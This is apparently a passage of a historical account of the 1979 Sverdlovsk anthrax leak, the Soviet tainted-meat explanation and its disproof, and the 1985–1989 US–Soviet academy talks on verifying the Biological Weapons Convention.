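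The doctors said farmers were short of fodder after a wet summer in 1978, so the authorities sold them a feed supplement made from ground slaughterhouse waste. By their account, a plant at Aramil, 15 km from the city centre, failed to sterilise one 29-ton lot properly, and private owners bought all of it between 25 and 29 March. When their animals fell ill, some owners slaughtered them without a vet's approval and sold the meat in the southern part of the city and its suburbs. The doctors reported 96 human cases. Seventeen people had anthrax of the skin and recovered. The other 79 had the intestinal form, and 64 of them died.

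Like the legends that covered the secret institutes, this story drew on a good deal of truth, and it could account for some awkward facts. About 30% of the patients worked at a single ceramics factory, and the doctors said that it had received 15 cattle carcasses, at least one of them infected. Surprisingly many of the victims were drivers, perhaps because drivers knew where private meat was on sale. The doctors reported that laboratories had found the same strain in the feed, the meat and the patients. Anthrax was also common in the region, which had recorded 156 outbreaks among animals between 1949 and 1978.

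In September Meselson told American officials that he found neither the 1980 US study nor the Soviet explanation satisfactory, although the Soviet story "seemed to hang together". The State Department complained that he had not pursued "tough questions" in Moscow. He had agreed to arrange an American tour for the doctors and to help them publish in an English-language journal, so he was now partly sponsoring the account he was trying to test.

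On 9 October Nikiforov repeated the account to a US National Academy of Sciences delegation led by Joshua Lederberg, which had come to Moscow for wider talks on biological weapons at Ovchinnikov's institute. The National Academy of Sciences (1986) summarised Lederberg's opening remarks, which he made before Nikiforov showed his slides. Lederberg said that people at the highest levels in Washington had sincerely adopted a "malignant interpretation" of the outbreak, and he hoped the discussion could "erase a needless point of controversy".

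Nikiforov lectured for two hours, showing photographs of the autopsies, and the next day he and Yampolskaya answered questions for two more hours, according to Rusten's notes in *Special Session with Dr. V.N. Nikiforov and Dr. Olga Yampolskaya* (1986). Nikiforov said that he had seen 100 to 120 cases of intestinal anthrax before 1979, all fatal, so saving 15 of the 79 patients in Sverdlovsk was unusual. He insisted that there had been no soldiers, or even policemen, in the hospital.

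Neither doctor could say much about how the patients had caught the disease. Bezdenezhnykh, who had collected that information, had died within the past month, and Burgasov had just retired. Yampolskaya had learned of the epidemiological data only in August, when she heard Bezdenezhnykh present them to Meselson.

Some of the answers also differed from what the doctors had told Meselson in August. They had said then that no two cases came from the same household and that the inner surface of the lungs was free of bleeding in every victim. Nikiforov now thought that perhaps ten families had had more than one case, and he conceded some bleeding in the lungs of one victim whose slides the Americans had seen. The American summary listed the point about families as new information and did not mention the contradiction. The contradiction mattered for the meat story because families share meals,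 so an outbreak of food poisoning would very likely have struck more than one person in some households.

Lederberg showed the two doctors a 1980 *New York Times* article with a map of places where émigrés had reported anthrax. One was Kashino, south-east of the city, which neither doctor had heard of. Evgeniy Sverdlov, the Soviet co-chairman, then gave an example of how rumours spread. He described a woman from Kiev who was sure after the Chernobyl accident that her hair would fall out and refused to believe her blood tests.

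### Lederberg's advice to Washington

Lederberg (1986) wrote in his first impressions, dated 12 October, that the doctors had left him in "very little doubt" that they were describing their own experience of managing an epidemic of intestinal anthrax. He added that any corroboration would have to come from the health ministry's epidemiological records. He thought it would be extremely imprudent for the US government to keep citing the epidemic as evidence of a treaty violation. He warned that other countries might stop believing American charges and that, if the meat story was true, Soviet officials would conclude that the US government cared more about propaganda than verification. He suggested that the government could stop mentioning the epidemic without retracting anything.

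Lederberg did not conclude that the Soviet Union was complying with the treaty. He considered the epidemic secondary to the question of what the military site near Sverdlovsk was for, which none of the medical questions had addressed. He noticed, for example, that soldiers with anthrax would probably have gone to a military hospital, so Nikiforov could honestly say that he had seen none. He suggested testing Soviet openness by asking what form of inspection Moscow would accept at the site.

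The distinction between the epidemic and the site was sound, because even a proven case of food poisoning would not have shown that the institute was innocent. The note's judgement about the epidemic itself was weaker. The doctors could testify to their patients' symptoms, but they knew about the feed, the carcasses and the illegal meat only from other people. Lederberg's advice also had a drawback that he did not discuss, since the epidemic was the most concrete reason Washington could give in public for asking about the site.

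Eleven days later, Lederberg (1986) supported the Soviet account more firmly. *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979, and Soviet Compliance* called it "very likely to be true" and dismissed most of the émigré testimony as hearsay, although the doctors' testimony about the meat was hearsay by the same standard. Lederberg may by then have received Meselson's notes, which he had not had in Moscow. But Meselson had spoken to the same small group of doctors, so the agreement between the two American reports was not independent confirmation. In November Lederberg sent his material to Major General Philip Russell, who commanded the US Army's medical research.

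### Why the account was convincing

The patients were real, and at least some of the people who described them were sincere. Yampolskaya very probably was sincere, because she later joined Meselson's investigation and co-authored the paper that disproved the story. She had worked in an intensive care unit during the outbreak and knew what she had seen there. A visitor could have correctly judged her honest and still learned almost nothing about Compound 19.

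It is harder to say what the senior men knew. Many years later, Meselson guessed that the lie began inside Compound 19, with officers who did not want to tell Moscow that they had killed dozens of Soviet citizens, but he has no direct evidence for this. He did see for himself how little the army told other officials. When the Soviet Foreign Ministry had to declare the location of the Sverdlovsk laboratory to the United Nations, the Ministry of Defence would not provide the coordinates, and the diplomat Nikita Smidovich asked Meselson for them. Soviet diplomats who denied the American charge may therefore not have known whether their denials were true.

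Some Soviet specialists had heard the truth. Shelokov (1994), in *Anthrax Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, passed on to Lederberg an account from a Russian virologist who had moved to the United States. The virologist said that his mother, an epidemiologist in Moscow, had told him in the early 1980s about an accidental release from a military laboratory. She did not take part in the talks with the Americans, and it would have been dangerous for anyone who did to say the same.

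The Americans had to rely on the people chosen to brief them. They could not visit Sverdlovsk, which was closed to foreigners, see the case records or interview the families. Lederberg suggested some of these steps in his October note, but as an option for diplomats to explore if they wanted to pursue the epidemic at all.

In April 1988 two of the Soviet doctors presented their account in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, at meetings Meselson had arranged. CIA analysts were unconvinced and subtitled their report on the Soviet explanation "The Deception Continues". They singled out the claim, among others, that so many of the dead were men because the head of the household got the largest portion of meat and drinking had damaged men's stomachs. Meselson called the tainted-meat account "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax, and in 1989 he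 told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

Other scientists who attended, including Alexander Langmuir, a former chief epidemiologist of the US Centers for Disease Control, thought the doctors had made a plausible case but needed more epidemiological and autopsy evidence. At an academy meeting in Washington that May, the Americans complained that the details had still not been formally published, according to the National Academy of Sciences (1988).

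### The fieldwork of 1992 and 1993

From 1990, Russian newspapers interviewed Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted the meat story. Late in 1991, Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief in 1979, told his environmental adviser, Alexei Yablokov, to find out what had caused the epidemic. Meselson knew Yablokov from a Soviet academy visit to the United States and offered to help. Yablokov agreed, provided somebody in the city invited Meselson, and the local university did. Meselson's team arrived in June 1992, shortly after Yeltsin had publicly blamed the military, and returned in August 1993.

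The team had to reconstruct the list of patients without the confiscated hospital records. It used:

- a government list of 68 people who had died, compiled from KGB files so that their families could receive compensation
- interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their relatives, under the direction of the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, Meselson's wife
- gravestones in the part of a city cemetery reserved for the victims
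- pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies
- various hospital lists and the full case histories of five survivors.

Three people on the government list turned out not to have had anthrax, and one unidentified man was missing from it. The corrected count was 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

Abramova and Grinberg had kept tissue and notes from the 1979 autopsies, and they published their findings in March 1993 with Yampolskaya and an American colleague. The autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the spores (Meselson, 1993, *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*). The characteristic damage was between the lungs. Nikiforov's slides of bleeding intestines could still have been genuine, because by the time patients died the bacteria had spread through the blood to most of their organs, according to *The sepsis model*, a review of how inhaled anthrax kills. Without the two pathologists,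 the investigators would have had little physical evidence against the claim of intestinal anthrax.

To trace the source, the team worked out where each patient had probably been during the day in the first week of April. It had both home and work addresses for 66 of the 77 patients. Of these, 57 had daytime locations in a narrow strip about 4 km long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Three of the remaining six had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them there.

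Five men who lived and worked in other parts of the city helped to fix the date. They had all attended military reserve classes that week at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April and the men went home every evening, so they must have breathed in the spores during the day. Weather records from the city's airport showed that a northerly wind blew along the strip from early morning until evening on 2 April. It blew from that direction in fewer than 2% of the reports for the rest of the month. The first patient fell ill on 4 April.

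Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages, all of which lay on the same line, extended into the countryside. At Abramovo, 50 km from Compound 19, sheep began to die on 5 April. Another of the six was Kashino, the place that neither Soviet doctor had heard of, where laboratory tests had confirmed anthrax in sheep from three farms. The pattern that Meselson had noticed in 1980 followed the wind rather than the highway. Some of the livestock documents that helped to disprove Burgasov's account came from Burgasov himself.

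Contaminated meat could not have produced this map. People mostly buy food near home and share it with their families, but these victims were linked by where they spent one working day. An infected carcass might explain the cases at the ceramics factory, and bad feed might explain a sick sheep in any one village, but neither explains why the factory, the reservists and the villages all lay along a single line that matched the wind on 2 April. Meselson had at first doubted a cloud because the cases appeared over such a long period, but the monkey experiments removed that objection. Fatal illnesses began up to 43 days after 2 April, most commonly after nine or ten.

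### What the study left unsettled

The death toll may be too low. The team did not interview anyone in Compound 19, and witnesses have put the number of deaths at about 105, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general in the Russian defence ministry, denied that there had been an accident at the base, asking how there could have been one when nobody there fell ill. The government's own list refutes this, because five of the people on it had lived in Compound 19.

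Meselson's critics, including Tom Mangold and Jeff Goldberg in their book *Plague Wars*, blame him for lending scholarly support to the Soviet explanation. He has replied that he wrote up what the Russians told him and should have made it clear that this was not necessarily his own view. That fairly describes his 1986 memorandum, but he went further in his public statements in 1988 and 1989. His distrust of the American case was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. The CIA had argued, for instance, that Soviet authorities used military forces almost exclusively to deal with the outbreak, but the 1994 paper found that soldiers took little or no part in the medical response. Nikiforov was right on this point. Meselson also kept asking to see the city, and when he finally got there he published the evidence that he had been wrong.

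Experts still disagreed after 1994 about how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson and colleagues estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores, while the US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to 10 kg in 1986. William Patrick, who had spent over 30 years in biological weapons research at Fort Detrick, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's numbers. Officers at the site said they had been doing legal defensive work, such as testing vaccines, which could have released a gram of spores but not kilograms. But any estimate depends on how easily inhaled spores infect people, and the two methods in Meselson's paper gave results that differed by a factor of 150.

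The map therefore proved a leak but did not show what the institute was making, as the paper acknowledged. Lederberg's question about the site's purpose was still open, and the best evidence came from insiders. Ken Alibek said Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and others from the programme said the leak began when maintenance staff failed to replace a filter in one of the production plant's vents.

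## The American and Soviet academies discuss biological weapons, 1985–1989

Joshua Lederberg opened the discussions between the American and Soviet academies of sciences in Moscow in June 1985. They lasted more than four years and included Nikiforov's two-hour lecture on the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The academies met five more times, and the last meeting included a visit to a military laboratory in Leningrad. Confidential summaries of the five later meetings survive in Lederberg's papers. The delegates became steadily more specific about how to verify compliance with the BWC, but the summaries show no sign that any of the Americans suspected how badly Moscow was violating it.

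The Americans came from the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), part of the US National Academy of Sciences. CISAC met regularly with a counterpart committee from the Soviet Academy, mostly to discuss nuclear weapons. CISAC never issued joint documents, conclusions or recommendations with its Soviet counterpart, and it did not make the discussions public, according to the National Academy of Sciences (1989) summary of the last meeting. Each side could report to its own government.

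The rule let people voice tentative ideas and kept either government from using a joint statement as propaganda. Moscow, for example, could have used a paper in which American scientists agreed that the treaty was working. But the rule also meant that few people outside the two governments could examine what the Soviet delegates said.

| Meeting | American side | Soviet side | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
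| Washington, 1–3 April 1986 | CISAC, led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky; Lederberg spoke on biological weapons | Led by the physicist Roald Sagdeev; V. Ustinov of the Foreign Ministry | Nuclear cuts, biological weapons, new missiles, missile defence, forces in Europe |
| Moscow, 8–9 October 1986 | Lederberg (chair), Bennett, Marks, Rich, Steinbruner, Woodward, Rusten | Sverdlov (chair), Drozdov, Dubinin, Ivanov, Lisov, Mirzabekov, Petrov, Sagdeev, Schvedkov, Shiyan, Ustinov | Control of biological weapons, mutual confidence, scientific co-operation |
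| Washington, 9–11 May 1988 | Lederberg (chair), Chanock, Marks, Rich, Shelokov, Steinbruner, Thier, Vandiver, Woodward, Rabinowitch, Rusten; Langmuir, Meselson and Schweitzer observed | Ivanov (chair), Lisov, Nemchinov, Prozorovskiy, Smidovich, Sverdlov, Yablokov | Current programmes, confidence, co-operation, arms control |
| London, 1–3 April 1989 | Lederberg (chair), Chanock, Monath, Shelokov, Steinbruner, Rabinowitch, Rusten | Ivanov (chair), Abarenkov, Lvov, Prozorovskiy, Rayevskiy, Sverdlov, two staff | Permitted research, site visits, toxins, vaccination of troops, reporting of epidemics, spread to other countries, exchanges |
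| Moscow and Leningrad, 6–7 October 1989 | Lederberg (chair), Chanock, Monath, Shelokov, Steinbruner, Rusten | Ivanov (chair), Abarenkov, Lvov, Prozorovskiy, Rayevskiy, Sverdlov | Bodies for verification, classes of agents, sites and activities to check, exchange of information, site visit |

### A separate group for biology

In April 1986 Lederberg used his part of a crowded CISAC agenda to argue for a separate group on biological weapons. He said there was no forum for sharing information on the subject or even defining the problem, and that distrust over it was spreading to other areas of arms control. He thought the military potential of the new biology was still ten or fifteen years away. According to the National Academy of Sciences, Ustinov replied that at their last review conference the parties to the BWC had been satisfied with how all countries were carrying out the treaty.

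The talk then turned to chemical weapons, and Paul Doty of Harvard asked how anyone could verify a ban if the other side had undisclosed stocks or illegal factories. This was also the most important question for biological weapons. Doty said he had studied the problem and saw no solution. Arms controllers call a hidden factory of this kind an undeclared site, meaning a place where relevant work is done that a party has not reported to its treaty partners. Nobody at the session asked what undeclared sites would mean for the BWC.

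Another American, Keeny, suggested that both countries give up their defences against chemical attack to show they were serious. Sagdeev found the idea interesting for chemical weapons but said it was impossible for biological ones. His answer was reasonable, since both countries needed vaccines and diagnostic tests anyway. It also meant that defensive research, the Soviet programme's best cover story, would continue under any agreement.

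### Moscow, October 1986

The new group first met at the Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry in Moscow. The institute's director, Yuri Ovchinnikov, was the programme's most influential scientific advocate. He was abroad that week and had asked his colleague Evgeniy Sverdlov to co-chair the meeting.

The Americans could have read accusations against Ovchinnikov, their absent host, in *The Wall Street Journal*. ConvergenceRI's *Averting biological warfare*, a reprint of a 1984 article, describes a series in the newspaper which claimed that three laboratories under his direction, in Moscow, in Leningrad and near Novosibirsk, were studying military uses of genetics. This was close to the truth. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, lists Biopreparat institutes at Obolensk in the Moscow region, in Leningrad, and at Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk. Lederberg had probably meant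 the same series when he told the April meeting that a *Journal* reporter had launched an anti-Soviet campaign based on uncertainties.

He raised the rumours gently in Moscow. He said that many Soviet biotechnology sites were rumoured to be doing weapons work, that the rumours encouraged Americans to match that work, and that the Soviet Union had no interest in letting groundless fears persist. He did not name any sites. His comments on verification drew little concrete response.

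Both delegations quickly agreed that biological weapons were extremely dangerous and had "no rational military utility for a superpower", as the National Academy of Sciences put it. The Americans believed this, and perhaps most of the Soviet scientists did too. But the agreement was not evidence about Soviet policy, because the officers who saw a use for the weapons were not part of the discussions.

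John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, said the good news was that the problem lay "almost entirely in the future, if at all". He argued that the treaty was in force and only one past incident (presumably Sverdlovsk) needed clearing up, so the two countries were preventing a problem rather than undoing one. This was a bolder claim than it may have sounded, because the US government had reported Soviet non-compliance with the BWC every year since 1984.

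Steinbruner also suggested controlling the weapons by watching for the transfer of civilian technology to the armed forces. He thought the relevant discoveries would come from medicine, and that nobody could or should stop them. Governments should therefore agree on rules of military conduct that would make such a transfer visible. This made sense for a country whose weapons work took place in military laboratories, but in the Soviet Union much of the transfer happened inside Biopreparat, which looked civilian.

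Lederberg worried about breakout, in which a country could quickly convert its permitted civilian knowledge and factories into a banned capability. He suggested secrecy as one sign that work had gone beyond what was permitted.

Sverdlov put the case for scientific contact most clearly. If he and Alexander Rich, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw each other often, he could discount an allegation that Rich was developing biological weapons, but he could not judge the allegation if he did not know Rich or his work. Many scientists thought the talks would build trust in this way. The argument assumes that knowing a colleague means knowing about all of his work, or at least that he would seem different if he were hiding something. Friendly contact could also lead a scientist to dismiss a true allegation as readily as a false one.

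Lederberg noted that the members of the Soviet delegation, apart from Ustinov, had very little background in the subject. They told the Americans privately that they had never met as a group before, and Ustinov said that he and another diplomat had briefed them about a week earlier. Sergei Drozdov, a virologist from the institute that made polio vaccine with American help, said he was glad to learn that the convention existed and was effective.

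O.M. Lisov of the Ministry of Defence was probably better informed, but he "did not utter one word" in the entire meeting. Lederberg noticed his dour expression but did not read much into it. Two unidentified men, whom the hosts described as experts, sat in for Sagdeev, and a camera recorded the whole meeting. Y.A. Schvedkov, a political scientist, gave the sharpest speech, in which he cited American press reports of weapons tests and said that he did not think anyone was violating the treaty. Lederberg thought the speech was obligatory and that nobody paid much attention to it.

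### The request for biotechnology

Lederberg saw from the start that the Soviet scientists were most interested in co-operating on research. Andrei Mirzabekov, a molecular biologist who had worked closely with Rich, complained that President Reagan wanted to limit Soviet access to biotechnology and genetic engineering. He said the first step towards confidence should be to relax those restrictions and exchange many more scientists.

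The request had an innocent explanation, since any ambitious researcher in a lagging field would have wanted Western methods and colleagues. But the weapons programme depended on the same techniques the delegates hoped to share. An American official could not have told whether the techniques would serve research or weapons by asking the scientists what they intended, because even an honest answer would have covered only their own laboratories.

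The American delegation asked for projects with real medical benefit and an equal contribution from each side. The delegates discussed the human genome, cancer, vaccines, plant genetics and inherited mutations. In London in 1989 they acknowledged that export controls made biotechnology a sensitive subject and that medical research was an easier one. The Americans toured the Shemyakin Institute that October and found that, despite the controls, it had world-class equipment, most of it made in the West. The summaries do not show whether anything Soviet scientists learned through the exchanges reached the weapons programme.

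### Washington, May 1988

The group planned to meet again in mid-1987 but did not meet until May 1988. By then the Soviet Union had made its first declaration under the data exchange that the BWC parties had agreed in 1986. Leitenberg reports that in October 1987 it listed five Ministry of Defence laboratories, including those at Sverdlovsk and Leningrad. Biopreparat's institutes formed a separate system from the ministry's laboratories.

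Nikita Smidovich of the Foreign Ministry told the Washington meeting that his government had gone beyond what the exchange required, for example by giving authors' names for papers from military laboratories. He complained that the American report for 1988 was late and that the first one had left out work done under contract at universities. The Americans handed over published reports on their programme. Frank Vandiver, the president of Texas A&M University, described the Army's test site at Dugway in Utah. The Soviet chairman, Vadim Ivanov, hoped his government would soon be able to present its defence programme in a similar way.

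Some of the discussion was about repairing damage done by Soviet statements. Lederberg raised a remark by the Soviet official Valentin Falin, who had been quoted as threatening a biological response to Reagan's missile-defence plan. Smidovich said the remark had been misunderstood. When an American complained that the Soviet press blamed the Pentagon for AIDS, the Soviet delegates immediately said that scientists knew this was untrue.

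On the second day the delegations visited the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland. They heard three research talks and took a short tour of a high-containment laboratory and an isolation unit for patients. The next day the Soviet delegates asked why security had been so heavy. The Americans answered that visitors could not roam freely among dangerous microbes. This was true, but a host with something to hide could have given the same answer. According to the National Academy of Sciences, the visit led both sides to ask what even an extensive inspection could reveal.

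The visit mattered mainly as a precedent. Ivanov recognised that it called for a visit in return and said he would try to arrange one. Smidovich and Lisov, who seemed to have instructions or at least permission from their ministries, proposed that scientists from both countries keep working on how to verify the treaty. The Americans agreed, provided the talks stayed unofficial.

According to a list of highlights attached to the summary, Soviet biologists were becoming familiar with arms control "and, hopefully, the USSR's own programs as disclosed" to the United Nations. The Americans had understood that these scientists might know little about their country's military biology. That was a good reason to educate them, but also a reason to trust their assurances less.

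### Limits by category and quantity

At the London meeting in April 1989 the delegates tried to fix what the BWC had left vague, the amount of dangerous material that a country could justify for peaceful purposes. Steinbruner proposed a scheme, which the National Academy of Sciences (1989) set out in detail. It sorted disease agents into three categories:

- **Extreme**: agents that kill quickly and spread efficiently from person to person. Steinbruner thought that no known agent belonged here and wanted to keep it that way.
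- **Serious**: agents that kill or disable many of those infected but do not spread efficiently between people.
- **Not regulated**: agents that can harm health but are too weak for significant military use.

He set two thresholds for the first two categories. A laboratory holding more than the lower amount would have to disclose and explain it, and nobody could hold more than the higher amount without an agreed exemption. For the extreme category, any amount would have to be disclosed. New or unlisted agents would count as extreme until both countries agreed otherwise, so that a state could not escape the rules by inventing a new agent. Vaccine makers could exceed the limits if they held ten times as much of the agent in killed or weakened form. Inspectors would check the stocks at all listed sites.

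A smaller group from both delegations sorted the known agents within a day, without dispute. In October, Colonel K. Rayevskiy of the Soviet Institute of Military Medicine returned with objections. He wanted more agents in the strict categories and lower thresholds, because he estimated that the American thresholds would let a country hold hundreds of tons of one agent. The Americans replied that stricter rules could hinder ordinary medical work, and the two sides referred the matter to a technical group.

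Rayevskiy, the Soviet officer, argued for the tighter limits, although Biopreparat had a plant in Kazakhstan that, according to slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011), could produce a comparable quantity within months of an order from Moscow. He may not have known about the plant, and his arithmetic was fair. But a low limit would not have constrained the programme as long as its plants were undeclared or idle. Steinbruner's scheme would have improved on Article I by replacing an argument about purpose with a measurement, but someone would still have had to find the material before measuring it.

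Alexis Shelokov, an American vaccine specialist, proposed that before a laboratory inspection the hosts should send floor plans, staff lists, recent papers and records of accidental infections. Visitors should then compare these with what they saw and interview employees at every level. V. Abarenkov, a Soviet arms control specialist, asked when such inspections would be required, a question the Americans had deliberately not addressed. Lederberg hoped that declared laboratories would open voluntarily. He explained that the aim was to give information about legal activities, not to pursue alleged violations.

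The Soviet scientists also showed some independence at the London meeting. They had met Rayevskiy only once before, kept asking him to clarify the Ministry of Defence's position, and sometimes disagreed with him. He had to explain, for example, why the Soviet army still vaccinated its soldiers against smallpox, which the World Health Organization had declared eradicated. He said that the disease might return naturally, that troops were the first to respond to disasters, and that the virus would make an impractical weapon because it would spread to unvaccinated civilians. The Livermore slides list smallpox among the programme's research subjects.

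### Committees of parliament

Soviet delegates made the most ambitious political proposal of the talks. In London, Abarenkov and Sergei Prozorovskiy, who directed Moscow's Gamaleya Institute of epidemiology, suggested a joint commission to review both countries' defence programmes. By October Prozorovskiy had changed the proposal to a pair of matching committees.

Each country would set up a committee under its parliament's foreign affairs committee. Two or three legislators would sit with senior officials, representatives of the academies and ten to twelve independent scientists, all serving four or five years. Each committee would monitor its own country's compliance and inspect the other country, for which its members would hold permanent visas. The press would cover its work, and citizens could report suspected breaches.

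The Americans were enthusiastic. They described how Congress already examined the defence programme through hearings and audits, and left a copy of the programme's environmental impact statement, which weighed more than two kilograms. Lederberg said the political changes in the Soviet Union made such ideas more credible. He had some reason to think so, since a new Soviet parliament had just begun to form committees.

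The scheme's clear advantage over the others was that it gave insiders somewhere to report. A technician in a secret laboratory knew more than any visitor could learn in a day. But the technician would have needed protection from the KGB, and the legislators would have needed the power to make generals answer. On 27 July, between the two meetings, Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, told a Politburo commission that biological weapons were the poor man's atom bomb and compared their cost favourably with that of other arms, according to notes by Vitaly Katayev reproduced in the Livermore slides.

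At the October meeting, Ivanov asked twice about American private firms and about laboratories abroad that worked for the US government, and said his own government was concerned about them. This fitted the old theory in Moscow that Nixon had moved the American weapons programme into private companies. Lederberg offered to find out more about the laboratories abroad and to answer more specific questions about the firms. The exchange showed him some of what Soviet officials believed, though he had no way of knowing how much that belief mattered.

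### A Saturday in Leningrad

The return visit that Ivanov had promised took place on 7 October 1989. Rayevskiy arranged for the Americans to see his own institute in Leningrad, but clearance came only the day before, and officials had to rush to amend the visas (Lederberg 1989). A member of the Soviet Academy's staff later told the Americans that the request had gone up to General Moiseyev, the Chief of the General Staff. The General Staff also ran the offensive programme, through its 15th Directorate. Its approval was a real concession, but it also suggests that the generals expected the visitors to find nothing important.

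Major General Victor Vladimirov, the director, received the five American delegates and Lynn Rusten. Rayevskiy and another colonel were with him, along with four other officers, two men in civilian clothes, two photographers and an interpreter. None of the other Soviet delegates came. Lederberg had said the day before that he was disappointed that they would not be coming, because Soviet scientists needed to see the institute as much as Americans did. Prozorovskiy knew the institute from joint work on vaccines, but Dmitry Lvov, who headed the Institute of Virology, had never been there.

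Vladimirov said that his institute did no classified work. Its four laboratories dealt with the detection of infectious diseases, their treatment, disinfection and vaccination. He said the institute reported to the military medical service and served all the armed forces. The visitors toured several buildings and saw parts of the detection and treatment laboratories, along with the institute's only high-containment laboratory. The equipment was primitive compared with what they had seen in Moscow.

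Lederberg asked about production, and Vladimirov said the institute made no vaccines and had no fermentation equipment, only test tubes and dishes. The visitors saw one small culture vessel, which was consistent with his account. Lederberg said a very low limit on quantities would therefore not interfere with the work of such an institute, and Rayevskiy agreed.

Robert Chanock, a virologist from the US National Institutes of Health, asked about research on giving vaccines as an inhaled mist. The officers said they had tried this on a small number of people without harm, but had not published the results. When the Americans asked for details, Rayevskiy said they would have to wait for a collaboration agreement with the US Army's institute at Fort Detrick. He was evidently bargaining for something the Soviet side wanted, so the refusal was not especially suspicious, but it meant the visitors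 could not examine the most militarily interesting work they heard about.

Lederberg then asked whether the institute's mission included defence against biological attack and, if not, whether other institutes did that work. Vladimirov replied to the first question that the diseases he studied occurred naturally, but that any protection against them would also help in a war, so the work would "kill two rabbits with one bullet". He does not seem to have answered the second question, and the summary records no follow-up. The Soviet Union had already declared four other military laboratories, so the Americans could have asked about them by name without making any accusation. In Leitenberg's account, those four belonged to the ministry's Institute of Microbiology, and only Leningrad came under military medicine.

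The visitors stayed for four hours instead of the planned two and shared a meal with their hosts. The conversation grew relaxed and covered Gorbachev's prospects and military spending. Vladimirov confirmed that the visitors were the first foreigners to enter his institute.

Elsewhere in the city, about 400 people worked at Biopreparat's Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations. Its director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain later that month, as the National Security Archive recounts. Even a perfectly thorough inspection of Vladimirov's buildings might have revealed nothing about Pasechnik's institute.

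### What the Soviet delegates knew

Of the people closely connected with the talks, only Ovchinnikov is well documented as having known about the programme, and he never attended a meeting of the biological weapons group. The summaries and Lederberg's notes contain no comparable evidence that anyone who did attend knew about it.

Ivanov comes closest. He was Ovchinnikov's deputy in 1986 and was running the institute by April 1989. He may be the later director who spoke about the first secret decree. If so, he learned about the programme at some point, but that doesn't show he knew about it when he led the delegation. In London he read out a list of proposals by another Soviet official, which included a complaint about the US Army. When asked to explain the complaint, he said he was only quoting.

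Some of the others probably did not know. Leitenberg reports that as late as the end of 1992 the Foreign Ministry said it did not know about Biopreparat's operations. The ministry might have said this even if it did know, but Smidovich had to ask Meselson where the Sverdlovsk laboratory was, which suggests that diplomats really had not been told. Smidovich and Ustinov therefore probably believed most of what they said. Abarenkov and Schvedkov, who worked at a political research institute, and Sagdeev, a space scientist, had no obvious need to know either. Alexei Yablokov, a biologist who attended in 1988, later helped Meselson to investigate Sverdlovsk, which would have been strange if he were protecting the secret.

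There is no evidence showing whether the others knew about the programme. Lisov and Rayevskiy worked for the ministry that directed it, so they were the most likely to have known something. But even officers were told only what their own work required, and Rayevskiy's institute was part of the medical service. Sverdlov, Mirzabekov, Petrov, Dubinin, Drozdov, Lvov and Prozorovskiy were prominent biologists and medical scientists. Some senior academicians helped keep the programme going, but most scientists at the Academy and the health ministry had no part in it.

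The apparent ignorance in Drozdov's remark about the treaty is weak evidence that he was an outsider. Pasechnik ran a weapons institute for years and said he learned only after defecting that its work broke a treaty, according to The Spectator (1993). He had reasons to present himself as innocent, but if he was telling the truth, a scientist could have worked for the programme and still been surprised by the BWC.

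Soviet scientists could also worry about biological weapons without knowing that their country had a programme. In 1983 Leonid Rvachev, who worked at the Gamaleya Institute, sent four Western scientists a mathematical model of how influenza spreads around the world. He feared that someone might use such models with genetically engineered weapons, and he asked for an international body to oversee them. ConvergenceRI quotes an American modeller who wondered whether Rvachev had heard something at work. Others found the model too complicated. Rvachev's letter did not mention a Soviet programme, and it gives little reason to think that Prozorovskiy, who later directed the institute, knew of one.

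### What the talks achieved

The talks gave people access to two military laboratories they would not otherwise have seen. Access to the one at Leningrad required the consent of the most senior officer in the Soviet armed forces. The talks also created a group of Soviet biologists who could discuss verification in detail. These scientists needed a briefing on the treaty in October 1986, but by April 1989 their government was asking them for recommendations, apparently with the next review conference in mind. Six months later they had their own inspection scheme to propose. Prozorovskiy told the Americans frankly that Soviet statistics on epidemics had been secret and distorted, and described efforts to publish better ones.

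Some of the relationships lasted. In November 1996 an American academy team went to Russia to set up joint research with the former Biopreparat institutes at Koltsovo and Obolensk (National Academy of Sciences, *Visit to Russia on Collaborative Research on Dangerous Pathogens*, 1996). Petrov, who had been on the Soviet side in the 1986 talks and was now a vice-president of the Russian Academy, received the visitors without much enthusiasm. The Ministry of Defence told the American embassy that a meeting was not necessary.

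## Defectors, denials and the first site visits, 1989–1992

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, asked Britain for asylum in late October 1989, about three weeks after Lederberg's group toured the military institute in the same city. American and British intelligence officers had suspected a secret Soviet programme for years, but they had convinced few outside scientists and had not persuaded their own leaders to act.

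### What Western agencies believed before the defection

The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a booklet for Congress, the armed forces and the public, concluded that the Soviet Union had gone far beyond what the BWC allows. It argued mainly that the effort was too large for any reasonable defensive or peaceful purpose. But the agency's director, Leonard Perroots, conceded in the foreword that peaceful and military research on disease were "virtually indistinguishable", which made violations extremely hard to identify. The case therefore depended on judging how much research was too much, and outsiders could see only part of that research.

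The booklet correctly cited the Sverdlovsk outbreak but also repeated the yellow rain charge, which was false. Many biologists doubted both claims in 1986, so the yellow rain charge probably made the agency's stronger claims harder to believe.

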